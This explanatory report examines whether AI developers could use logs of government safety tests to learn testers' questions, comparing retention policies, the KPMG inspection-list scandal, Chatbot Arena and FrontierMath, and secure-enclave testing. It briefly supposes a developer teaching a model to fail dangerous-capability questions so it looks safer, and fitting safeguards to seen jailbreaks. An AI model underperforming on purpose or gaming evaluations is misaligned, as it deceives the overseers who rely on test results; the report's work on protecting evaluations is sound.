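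To fine-tune a model, a tester must supply examples for it to learn from. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which developers could offer some deeper forms of access without handing over the model's weights. If fine-tuning worked this way, the tester would send those examples to the developer.

Such a file can contain the correct answers, which test prompts usually lack. The British institute says it might, for example, train a model on question-and-answer sets in the subject under test. It keeps the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities separate from those it uses for scoring, so the file should reveal the style and subject of the scored questions without including them.

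Support messages are easy to overlook. To sort out a fault like the configuration problem that spoiled the British institute's check of GPT-5.5, a tester has to explain what it was trying to do, and it may attach a failed request. An older Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, allowed the company to keep data associated with a bug report for 10 years.

### An invented test with all the text deleted

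The following example and its numbers are invented. A government institute tests an unreleased model for two weeks from a single account. The developer immediately deletes every prompt and answer but keeps the time and size of each request and any classifier flags.

In the first week, the institute asks the model 400 biology questions 10 times each and has it attempt 30 hacking tasks 20 times each. In the second week, it repeats three of the hacking tasks 100 times each. Each step the model takes in a hacking attempt is a separate request. The institute ends any attempt that reaches 80 requests, and attempts that finish earlier take 30 on average.

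| Part of the test | Attempts | Requests | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, week 1 | 400 × 10 = 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 requests flagged for biology |
| Hacking, week 1 | 30 × 20 = 600 | (360 × 30) + (240 × 80) = 30,000 | Hacking flags in every attempt |
| Hacking, week 2 | 3 × 100 = 300 | (150 × 30) + (150 × 80) = 16,500 | Hacking flags in every attempt |
| Total | 4,900 | 50,500 | |

The developer can work out how many questions the biology test had from the order of the requests. The same sequence of 400 request sizes occurs 10 times, so there were 400 questions. The classifier flagged the same 120 positions each time, so it classified 30% of the questions as dangerous. The other 280 could be harmless background questions or dangerous ones that the classifier missed. The record doesn't show whether the model answered any of the questions correctly.

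The record of the hacking test reveals much more. Each request in an attempt includes the whole conversation so far, so requests grow until the attempt ends, and their size drops when the next one begins. By counting these drops, the developer can tell that the institute made 600 attempts in the first week. The first requests come in 30 sizes, each occurring 20 times, so the developer can infer that there are 30 tasks with 20 attempts at each. It can also tell that the institute limits each attempt to 80 requests, because 240 attempts stop at exactly that number and none goes further.

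The other 360 attempts ended early. If they all ended because the model had succeeded, its success rate was 360 ÷ 600, or 60%. The developer would then have a good estimate of the score without having kept any of the test's text. If the model sometimes stopped because it had given up, the true rate would be lower.

A developer could more easily misread the institute's priorities. Hacking accounts for 46,500 of the 50,500 requests, or 92%, but mostly because each hacking attempt takes so many requests. The institute may have cared just as much about biology.

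The developer could try to guess the pass mark from the second week of the record. Each of the three repeated tasks had ended early in 10 of its first 20 attempts. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 50% has a standard error (a measure of how far chance alone might shift the result) of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. With 100 attempts, it falls to 5 points. The institute evidently wanted a more precise figure for these tasks, perhaps because its pass mark was near 50%. The developer couldn't be sure, because the institute might also have suspected that the tasks were faulty.

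Switching off the classifiers would remove the flags but leave the rest of the calculations for the hacking test unchanged. Running several attempts at once would make the counting harder, unless the developer also kept a label linking the requests in each attempt.

### What developers say they keep

In November 2025 and again in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recorded developers' terms for outside testing before release. The terms cover outside testers generally, and none is specific to governments.

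| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Zero data retention for outside evaluations | Not specified | 2025: Anthropic's website |
| OpenAI | Zero data retention on request, if technically feasible | The same, but "not always possible" for some new models or products | 2025: no source given; 2026: the company's own survey answer |
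| Google DeepMind | Neither logged nor retained, though testers share text where both sides agree | The same | The company's own survey answers in both years |
| xAI | Neither logged nor retained | Not specified | 2025: the company's own survey answer |
| Z.ai | Neither logged nor retained | No outside testing commissioned | The company's own survey answers in both years |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Not specified | No statement in either year |

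In the survey's 2025 edition, five developers made some statement about keeping testers' text, but in 2026 only OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Anthropic and Meta answered other questions about outside testing in 2026, but the published survey shows no answer from either on logging. A missing answer is not evidence that a company has started keeping testers' text. OpenAI's qualification is a greater concern for government testers, because they most often examine unreleased models.

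A developer's promise not to log a test also does little if the tester hands over the same material. Outside groups chose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the outputs after receiving "all analyses, raw data, and evaluation materials".

### The exceptions to zero data retention

Anthropic made the largest exception on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero data retention. Its reason is that some attacks can be detected only by analysing many requests together, which requires storing them first.

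By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in some cases, such as after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *How long do you store personal data* describes Anthropic's general policy for business products, which allows the company to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

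A government test of dangerous abilities would constantly trigger such flags if the classifiers were running. The exception for flagged material could therefore cover the most sensitive part of the test.

Anthropic's 30-day rule is for customers, and its published explanation does not mention government testers. But the rule also covers organisations with zero data retention, the setting Anthropic had said outside evaluators use. It took effect more than six weeks before the British institute's hacking tests of Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic may therefore have had the text of those tests, unless the institute had negotiated separate terms.

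Anthropic later announced a less strict version of the rule for businesses. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers will keep the 30 days of data on their own servers or with a cloud provider, where automated systems will check it. Until this arrangement is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models covered by the rule, without Anthropic keeping their text.

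Some features require Anthropic to store data even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. When a customer requires answers in a fixed format, Anthropic can store the description of that format, including tool definitions, for up to 24 hours. This description could reveal how a tester had set up a task.

OpenAI reaffirmed zero data retention in August 2026 but reserves the right to withdraw the setting from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. OpenAI would then keep their text in encrypted logs that its staff could not review unless the law required it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safeguards for these customers examine each interaction separately. The company is testing a system called Private Safety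 Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests.

The new system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's article describes the signal as a label for the type of activity. In a government test, OpenAI would learn little from a label such as "hacking" that it did not already know from arranging access. A series of timestamped labels could reveal more, as the invented example shows.

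A court can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in the New York Times' copyright case against the company. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. Text stored for 30 days is less protected, because a court could order the company to keep it before it is deleted.

None of these terms includes a promise to delete metadata, so the number and times of requests can be kept even under zero data retention. The European Commission's power to have logging switched off is broader.

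### What testers have asked for

UK AISI has publicly asked for protection from logging, giving "non-logging guarantees" as an example of how evaluators could protect the integrity of their tests. It also wanted to agree with companies on how much it would share, so that they could trust and act on its results without learning its full methods. This was a statement of the institute's priorities and does not establish what any developer has since agreed to.

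After a test, OpenAI reviews what outside assessors write about its unreleased models, so it can read about their methods before publication even if it kept no log. According to OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute, METR reported that one such review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

The published excerpts of OpenAI's contracts with private testers give OpenAI much more control over the testers' work product than the CIA had on RDINet, where the committee owned its staff's work product. The excerpts, which appear in OpenAI's 2025 account, treat this work as OpenAI's confidential information but let testers use it for research and non-commercial publication if OpenAI approves the text first. One clause provides for OpenAI to license the work back to the tester "as applicable", which suggests that OpenAI owns it under some contracts.

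These contracts do not show what terms governments have. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial or governance ties to CAISI or the British institute, and that some government testers prefer not to make their full findings public.

### What anyone is known to have inferred

There is no public evidence that a developer has used its records to work out a government tester's priorities, pass marks or blind spots. The CIA reconstructed much of what Senate staff had read, but it used detailed monitoring data rather than request counts. Anthropic searched test runs in July 2026, but they were its own rather than a government tester's.

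The nearest known case among AI developers comes from the British institute's joint work with OpenAI in 2025. The institute's attacks set off many warnings, so OpenAI learned something about how the institute's work was proceeding. But the institute was helping OpenAI improve its safeguards and had good reason to let it see this information.

Developers already infer what customers are doing from patterns in their requests. Anthropic says its classifiers need to analyze many requests together to find espionage or extortion campaigns, and OpenAI's new system has a similar purpose. The same methods could identify the stages of a government test, especially if the tester had its own account. The existence of these tools does not show whether a company would use them that way.

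At least one organisation has chosen not to take the risk. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models on puzzles, some of which it keeps private. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that after Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, the foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because they would have exposed the private puzzles. The foundation did not need to show that Anthropic would misuse them. It would have to replace any puzzle that leaked, whereas refusing the test only left one model without a verified score.

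## Whether knowing the test helps the tested prepare

A developer that had seen the ARC Prize Foundation's private puzzles might raise its model's score without improving the model. It might also study the puzzles its model failed and fix the underlying weakness, which would benefit everyone. The more often knowledge of a test raises scores without improving models, the stronger the case for hiding government tests from developers.

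### Telling repair from fitting

Repair here means a change that lowers a model's failures on a given kind of question, including questions the developer has not seen, while fitting lowers failures only on the questions the developer has seen. Most changes are probably a mixture, and fitting need not be dishonest. An engineer who blocks a reported jailbreak by filtering out its wording may believe that the weakness is gone. The British institute predicted that further testing of GPT-5.6 would find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had fixed, which amounts to predicting that some of the fixes were fitting.

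A tester can tell repair from fitting with a held-out test, made up of items the tested party has never seen. The following example uses invented numbers.

An institute uses the same method to write 400 requests for dangerous help with biology, then randomly splits them in half. It sends one half to a model, which gives dangerous help for 80 of the 200 requests. The developer logs these requests and spends a month improving the model's safeguards. The institute then sends all 400 requests to the new version.

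| | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests the developer has seen | 80 failures (40%) | 10 failures (5%) |
| 200 held-out requests | Not sent; about 40% expected | 50 failures (25%) |

Failures fell from 40% to 5% on the requests the developer had seen, but only to 25% on the held-out half. If the institute had repeated only the seen requests, it would have reported only the larger drop. Pure repair would have brought the held-out half to about 5% as well, while pure fitting would have left it at about 40%. About 15 of the 35 points of improvement on the seen requests are therefore repair, and the other 20 are fitting.

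With 200 requests in each half, a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 points. If each half had only 20 requests, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. A tester with a few dozen hacking tasks could therefore hold back half and still be unable to tell whether a developer had fitted its model to the rest.

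The institute did not send the held-out requests to the first version because the developer would have logged them too. It relied on the random division to make the two halves about equally hard. A tester that held back its hardest questions would find a gap even if the developer had done nothing wrong. A held-out set can be used only once unless the tester can keep the requests out of the log.

### KPMG and the regulator's inspection lists

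An American audit scandal produced a rough version of this comparison by accident. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of the audits that accounting firms perform on US public companies. It keeps its method of choosing audits secret, and it keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. From 2015 to 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained both. KPMG admitted the facts in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

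The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the criteria for choosing them, and the focus of each inspection.

The 2015 list arrived too late for KPMG to do much with it, because the firm had already locked the working papers of all but two of the audits. But Sweet's superiors had him tell some of the partners in charge of audits why the PCAOB had picked theirs, which helped the partners tailor their answers to the inspectors. He also helped a consultant hired by KPMG build a model to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in 2016.

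In March 2016 a PCAOB inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada, learned that he had missed a promotion. Later that month he called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients the PCAOB planned to inspect. This time the list was useful because KPMG could still edit the working papers. It had issued its reports on these audits, but under professional standards it had 45 days to assemble the final files.

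KPMG staff reviewed the audit papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions to the audit teams. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the work was a routine review of all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme. The revisions might satisfy an inspector, but KPMG had already issued its audit opinions to investors.

KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. The firm had often drawn criticism for its work on banks' loan-loss allowances, the money set aside for loans that may not be repaid. In the 2016 results, the PCAOB made no comments on general allowances. It also singled out as unusually good two of the bank audits whose papers Sweet had reviewed, and wanted to understand why. Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw KPMG's dealings with the inspectors, worried that without the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle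 to explain them.

After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected 10 other bank audits to replace those KPMG had known about in advance. It found deficient work on loan-loss allowances in six of them.

Ten audits is a small sample, and the order does not describe any attempt to match the replacement banks with the original ones. Inspectors who knew about the scheme may have looked harder the second time. KPMG had been trying to improve this part of its audits through its monitoring programme since before the 2016 list leaked, so some of the improvement could have been real. But a real improvement should have reached the replacement audits too, since KPMG had performed them in the same year. Whittle's worry also suggests he did not think the improvement had reached them.

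In February 2017 Wada supplied another list, this time of 47 companies. KPMG was still auditing them, so it could have improved the audits as well as the papers. When Sweet asked what to do with the list, David Middendorf, who ran the national office responsible for audit quality, replied that it was "too good not to use". One of the partners whom Sweet warned about a coming inspection became suspicious. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant papers.

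The value of the lists therefore depended on what KPMG could still change when it received them. AI developers are in a better position than KPMG was in 2015, because much government testing happens before release, when they can still alter the model. Even after release, they can change the safeguards or prepare their next model.

### The penalties and the collapse of the prosecutions

KPMG paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered separate misconduct by staff who shared answers to internal training exams. KPMG now locks its electronic working papers within two business days of issuing a report. The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

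In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud, a crime that requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

In December 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property under the wire fraud law. In July 2023 the prosecutors in the KPMG case conceded, in an affirmation filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, that the inspection lists were not property either. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports that the court granted the prosecutors' motion in December 2023 and sent the case back for dismissal.

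By March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet, Whittle and Holder, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served an eight-month sentence.

The reversals depended on the meaning of "property" and do not affect KPMG's admissions. But the prosecutors' reasoning could matter for secret AI tests. They conceded that the lists were valuable only for exercising regulatory power, even though the PCAOB had spent time and money making them. A court might take the same view of a government institute's test questions, which would make it hard to convict a developer of wire fraud for misusing them. The SEC could still punish KPMG because auditors must follow professional ethics rules. A developer in voluntary testing would probably be bound mainly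 by whatever agreement it had signed.

### A lawmaker's searches at a 2026 hearing

KPMG got its information from people who had worked for the regulator. In February 2026 the US Justice Department got information about an overseer from its own computers, as the CIA had done in 2014.

The department had invited members of Congress to read less-redacted versions of its files on the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Members read them on four department computers, each using a personal login. On 11 February Pam Bondi, then attorney general, appeared before the House Judiciary Committee with a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". Photographs of the page show the numbers and short descriptions of at least eight files, according to CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*.

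Time reported that Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the committee, confirmed the searches were hers. The department acknowledged that it logged every search and said it did so to protect victims' information. It did not explain why Bondi had brought the record to the hearing, according to Daily Sabah's *US lawmakers demand probe after DOJ tracks Epstein file searches* (2026).

The department had given the members a narrower warning than the Senate staff got on RDINet. Its invitation mentioned that it would log the dates and times of their visits but not that it would log their searches, according to a letter to Bondi from House Oversight Democrats (2026). Jayapal signed the letter with two other senior Democrats. They write that she visited about 23 hours before the hearing, and they accuse the department of pulling her record in that time to prepare Bondi for partisan attacks.

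The photographs support the claim that someone pulled the record, but the claim about its purpose comes only from Bondi's opponents. The logging itself drew broader criticism, including from the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who said nobody should be tracking members' reading but assumed the tracking was an oversight, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches*.

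At the hearing, Jayapal pressed Bondi about two of the files on the list. One was an e-mail exchange in which the department had blacked out a prominent Emirati's address, and the other was an e-mail that named dozens of people under the subject line "Epstein victim list". Anyone who had read the list could have predicted both subjects. But Bondi did not need to have seen it to give her reported reply, in which she criticised her predecessor, Merrick Garland, and dismissed Jayapal's questions as "theatrics".

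The case is therefore good evidence that a log of what overseers read can help predict what they will ask, and that an institution can retrieve such a log within a day. The CIA's search could not show this, because the Senate study was nearly finished. There is little sign that the prediction improved Bondi's answers. A log can also put pressure on an overseer, as the CIA's crimes report did. Bringing Jayapal's search history to a public hearing may have had the same effect, whatever Bondi intended.

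### What users' prompts are worth to an AI developer

Balloccu and colleagues warned in 2024 that academics testing OpenAI's models through the ChatGPT website had exposed many benchmark questions to the company, which could use conversations there for training. This is less of a concern for government tests, which now usually run through an API, but the developer still receives every question.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much having such questions helps a developer. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's place on a public leaderboard, which developers care about a great deal. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives all the prompts sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated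 that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly published weights together received 29.7%.

The Arena is easier to prepare for than a test with new prompts every day should be, because users repeat themselves and each other. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 short conversations that the AI company Cohere had received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts sent in December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting prompts with nearly the same meaning.

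They then trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training material (zero, 30% or 70%). To score the copies, they used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts collected from the site. For each prompt, another model, GPT-4o, compared the copy's answer with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

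| Share of training material from the Arena | Arena-Hard: wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy with the most Arena data won 112% more often than the copy with none. Its score fell slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The Arena data had made the model better at the Arena's kind of prompt but not at answering questions in general.

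Singh and colleagues treat the 500 prompts as held out from training. If they were, the gain would count as repair in a comparison of seen and held-out items like the one in the invented example, because it extends to new questions of the same kind. Only a different kind of test, MMLU, showed how narrow the gain was. Similarly, if a developer learns the style of a government tester's questions from a log, its model may do as well on new questions in that style as on the old ones, and the tester could mistake a narrow repair for a broad one.

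Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can also use the prompts without training on them, by studying them to decide how much of each type of material to train on or by using a few to generate similar examples. A promise not to train on a tester's questions would not obviously rule out either method.

Many of the researchers who wrote the study work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began it after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals, and they disclosed this. They also thought developers were probably already exploiting their Arena data, but they inferred this from the importance of the rankings, without observing any developer do it.

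### The leaderboard's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected to the 112% figure because the experiment had used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, and so did not measure a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's human rankings. That correlation does not prove that a model would gain as much on the Arena, since training could teach it to please the AI judge more than it pleases people.

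LMArena is right that nobody has demonstrated a gain of that size on the live site. The model without Arena data was also weak by this measure, losing about three comparisons in four, so a stronger model might have had less to gain. But LMArena's objection matters less for the comparison with government testing, which also often relies on fixed questions and AI graders.

The two sides also disagreed about a way to prepare that requires no training. Singh and colleagues found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only one version's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Luck affects every score, so the best of many will usually be too high.

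The size of this effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

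A trial on the real site showed a smaller effect than the simulation. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, well within the margins of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena had first defended itself by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that a developer could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. LMArena later proposed that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Those votes would work much like a held-out test, since the developer could not have used them to choose which version to release.

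A developer with a log of a government test could make the same kind of choice by giving the recorded questions to several candidate models, grading the answers itself and releasing the version that did best. The tester's next result on the same questions would then be too favourable, even though no question had entered the training data.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In 2025 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's contractual access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems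 with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not have the same advantage.

Critics raised the issue in a forum thread titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, where Epoch AI responded that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the material. Other participants quoted OpenAI as denying that it had used the problems in any way to guide development of its o1 or o3 models. The denial covers more than the agreement, since a developer can use test questions to guide development without training on them. The exchange produced no evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no direct way to check.

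The set of 50 was supposed to provide that check. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions the company had, critics would have grounds for suspicion. But OpenAI would still receive the text of the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or look for gaps in its model's knowledge that the problems revealed. A complete log of a government test would put a developer in much the same position, with the questions but not the official answers.

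In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, leaving 338 in the full set. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. Such errors can occasionally help to detect cheating, because a model that reproduces the mistakes in an answer key has probably learned from the key. This method would not work against a developer that had only a log of the questions.

### How far this evidence applies to secret government tests

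There appears to be no documented case of a developer using logs of a government's tests to prepare for later ones. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used British and American testers' attacks to repair their safeguards, but the testers had supplied those attacks for that purpose.

KPMG's case is the closest match in some respects, because a public body was checking a private company in secret and the company wanted to avoid criticism from its regulators. But KPMG knew which audits the inspectors would open next. A developer that reads a log learns what a tester has already asked, which helps only if the tester repeats the question or asks a similar one.

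An institute that wants to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's needs to give both the same questions, or questions of equal difficulty. Its tests may therefore overlap from one model to the next far more than the Arena's prompts do from month to month. If so, a log would help a developer more than the Arena's repetition rate suggests.

However, a log contains much less material than the Arena data. The Cohere models each processed about 166,000 training examples (1,300 steps of 128 examples), so the copy with the most Arena data drew well over 100,000 of them from the site. A government test might contain a few hundred questions. That is enough to block those particular questions, but a developer would have to generate many similar ones to expect the kind of general gain Singh and colleagues measured.

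Developers want high scores on the Arena and FrontierMath, but when a government tests whether a model can help build a weapon, a low score is the reassuring result. Training the model on the correct answers would make it look more dangerous. To make it look safer, a developer would have to remove the relevant knowledge, which might be a real improvement, or teach the model to fail on questions like the tester's, which would be deliberate deception. The benchmark evidence is a poor guide to how often a company would deceive a tester this way.

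In tests of safeguards, a developer wants its model to refuse, and blocking requests the developer has already seen is ordinary engineering. Fitting a model to the test is therefore more likely for safeguards than for dangerous abilities, and harder to distinguish from good work. It can make the tester's second result misleading even if nobody intends to deceive.

Developers also have more reason to prepare for the European Commission's evaluations, which can lead to fines, than for tests by CAISI or the British institute, where a bad result could embarrass them or delay a release.

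No developer is known to have prepared from its logs, but this is only weak evidence that none do. Developers hold the records that would prove such preparation, and governments do not publish enough of their results for outsiders to compare scores on questions developers have seen with scores on held-out ones. KPMG's 2016 results impressed the PCAOB's inspectors, who did not detect the firm's scheme from them. The PCAOB learned of the scheme because a KPMG partner grew suspicious and the firm reported itself. It did not inspect audits that KPMG had not known about in advance until after that.

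## Whether a system can be secured without its owner reading the tests

A developer cannot use test questions to prepare its model if it has never read them. But it still has to protect the model's weights, notice when someone steals a tester's login, and find out what happened if a test goes wrong. Some of these tasks require reading the test, but someone other than the developer could do that.

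### Which security jobs need the text

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the security risks of letting outsiders test AI models, with controls for each. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The project excluded tests by government regulators, but a stolen login is much the same problem whether it belongs to a regulator or another outside tester.

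Most of the controls do not involve reading the tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, narrow permissions and monitoring for unusual activity to protect against stolen logins. They also recommend logins that expire automatically, so that access does not outlast the test. A developer can use metadata alone to spot a login from an unusual location or a jump in requests.

Two of the controls could expose a tester's work. Hurel and colleagues suggest reviewing session logs to prevent theft of the model, and reviewing query patterns to stop someone from working out how to reproduce its abilities. Limiting the number of requests would partly address the second risk, because copying a model by querying it takes a great many requests.

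For ordinary question-and-answer access, they rate only jailbreaks as a high risk. This is awkward for safety testing because testers are often looking for jailbreaks. The developer mainly worries that a jailbreak will leak, and reading the tester's prompts does little to prevent that. The recommended controls include time limits on access and responsible disclosure agreements.

None of the seven risk categories covers a developer learning a tester's questions. A position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), had already argued that existing methods of outside testing do not adequately protect evaluators' secrets.

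Someone must follow what a model is doing to notice that it has begun attacking real systems. The tester can do this, as Anthropic asked its outside testers to do after the incidents of July 2026, but the tester's own security then matters more. On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Investigating an incident afterwards requires a record, but someone other than the developer can hold it.

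### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the developer still sees | Security need it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention switched off | The text while the model answers; metadata afterwards | Detecting stolen logins | The developer has no text to investigate later |
| Logs open only to a separate security team | The text, through that team; metadata | Detecting misuse and investigating it | The tester must trust people the developer employs |
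| Encrypted logs, with the key held by a third party | The text while the model answers; metadata | Investigating incidents | Fees for the keyholder, and delay |
| Model hosted by a government or neutral body | Whatever the host passes on | The host takes over detection and investigation | A site secure enough to hold the weights |
| Secure enclave | The length of the run, the amount of data, and any test code the tester has not hidden | Keeping the weights from the tester; limiting what a stolen login can do | Special hardware, and staff time to review code |

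Zero data retention, described earlier, means switching retention off. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said at some point that they offer testers some version of it. The developer and tester agree the terms before the developer issues the account, and the tester keeps its own transcripts.

The servers still handle the text in readable form, so only the developer can know whether every copy has been deleted. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that even with such a setting and a contract, test questions could accidentally end up in a model's training data. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. That study is evidence that leaks are common, but not that testers' logs caused them.

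If a separate security team handles monitoring, the developer stores the text where the people who train its models cannot open it. An automated system flags suspicious exchanges, and a named reviewer gives a reason before reading one. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its Mythos-class models works much like this for customers. Using a separate team meets more of the developer's security needs than switching retention off, but RDINet shows the risk of relying on it. The CIA's monitors also belonged to a separate unit, and they reported on the Senate staff within days of a lawyer's request. Separating the staff protects a tester only if the developer's lawyers and managers cannot order the team to open a record.

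An outside keyholder can prevent the developer from reading the log on its own. The keyholder creates a pair of keys, one that can only encrypt data and one that decrypts it, and gives the developer the first. The developer's system encrypts each exchange as soon as the model has answered and deletes the readable version. Nobody at the developer can then open the log without the keyholder, provided the developer has kept no second, readable copy. The encrypted logs that OpenAI would keep for customers who lose zero data retention are a related idea. The keyholder has to respond quickly, because the EU code gives a developer five days to send its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

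Hosting the model elsewhere avoids this problem because the questions never reach the developer. The developer sends a copy of the weights to the host, the tester runs its questions there, and the host deletes the copy afterwards. Anyone can already do this with a model whose weights are public. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable weights of a leading closed model in order to keep a benchmark secret, although some have had access to weights for other kinds of test. CAISI's classified testing might work this way.

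Developers have good reason to hesitate before sharing a model's weights, since every extra copy could be stolen. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site, where it is harder to remove data. That is safest for the weights, but it would put testers in the same position as the Senate staff, who worked at a site run by the agency they were investigating.

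### How an enclave test works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. It allows a tester to run questions on a developer's model without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights.

The seal begins with the chip, which derives a private key for signing messages from secret numbers its manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who removed the memory and examined it would find only scrambled data.

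Trask and colleagues describe a test in these steps:

1. The developer or the tester rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. The only special power this gives them is to switch it off.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on its software and checks it.
3. If they need to, the two sides exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the real ones.
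4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and its own code. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The signed report contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software. Changing the software changes its hash. Each side checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the report includes a random number that side has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects and sends its data only if they all match.

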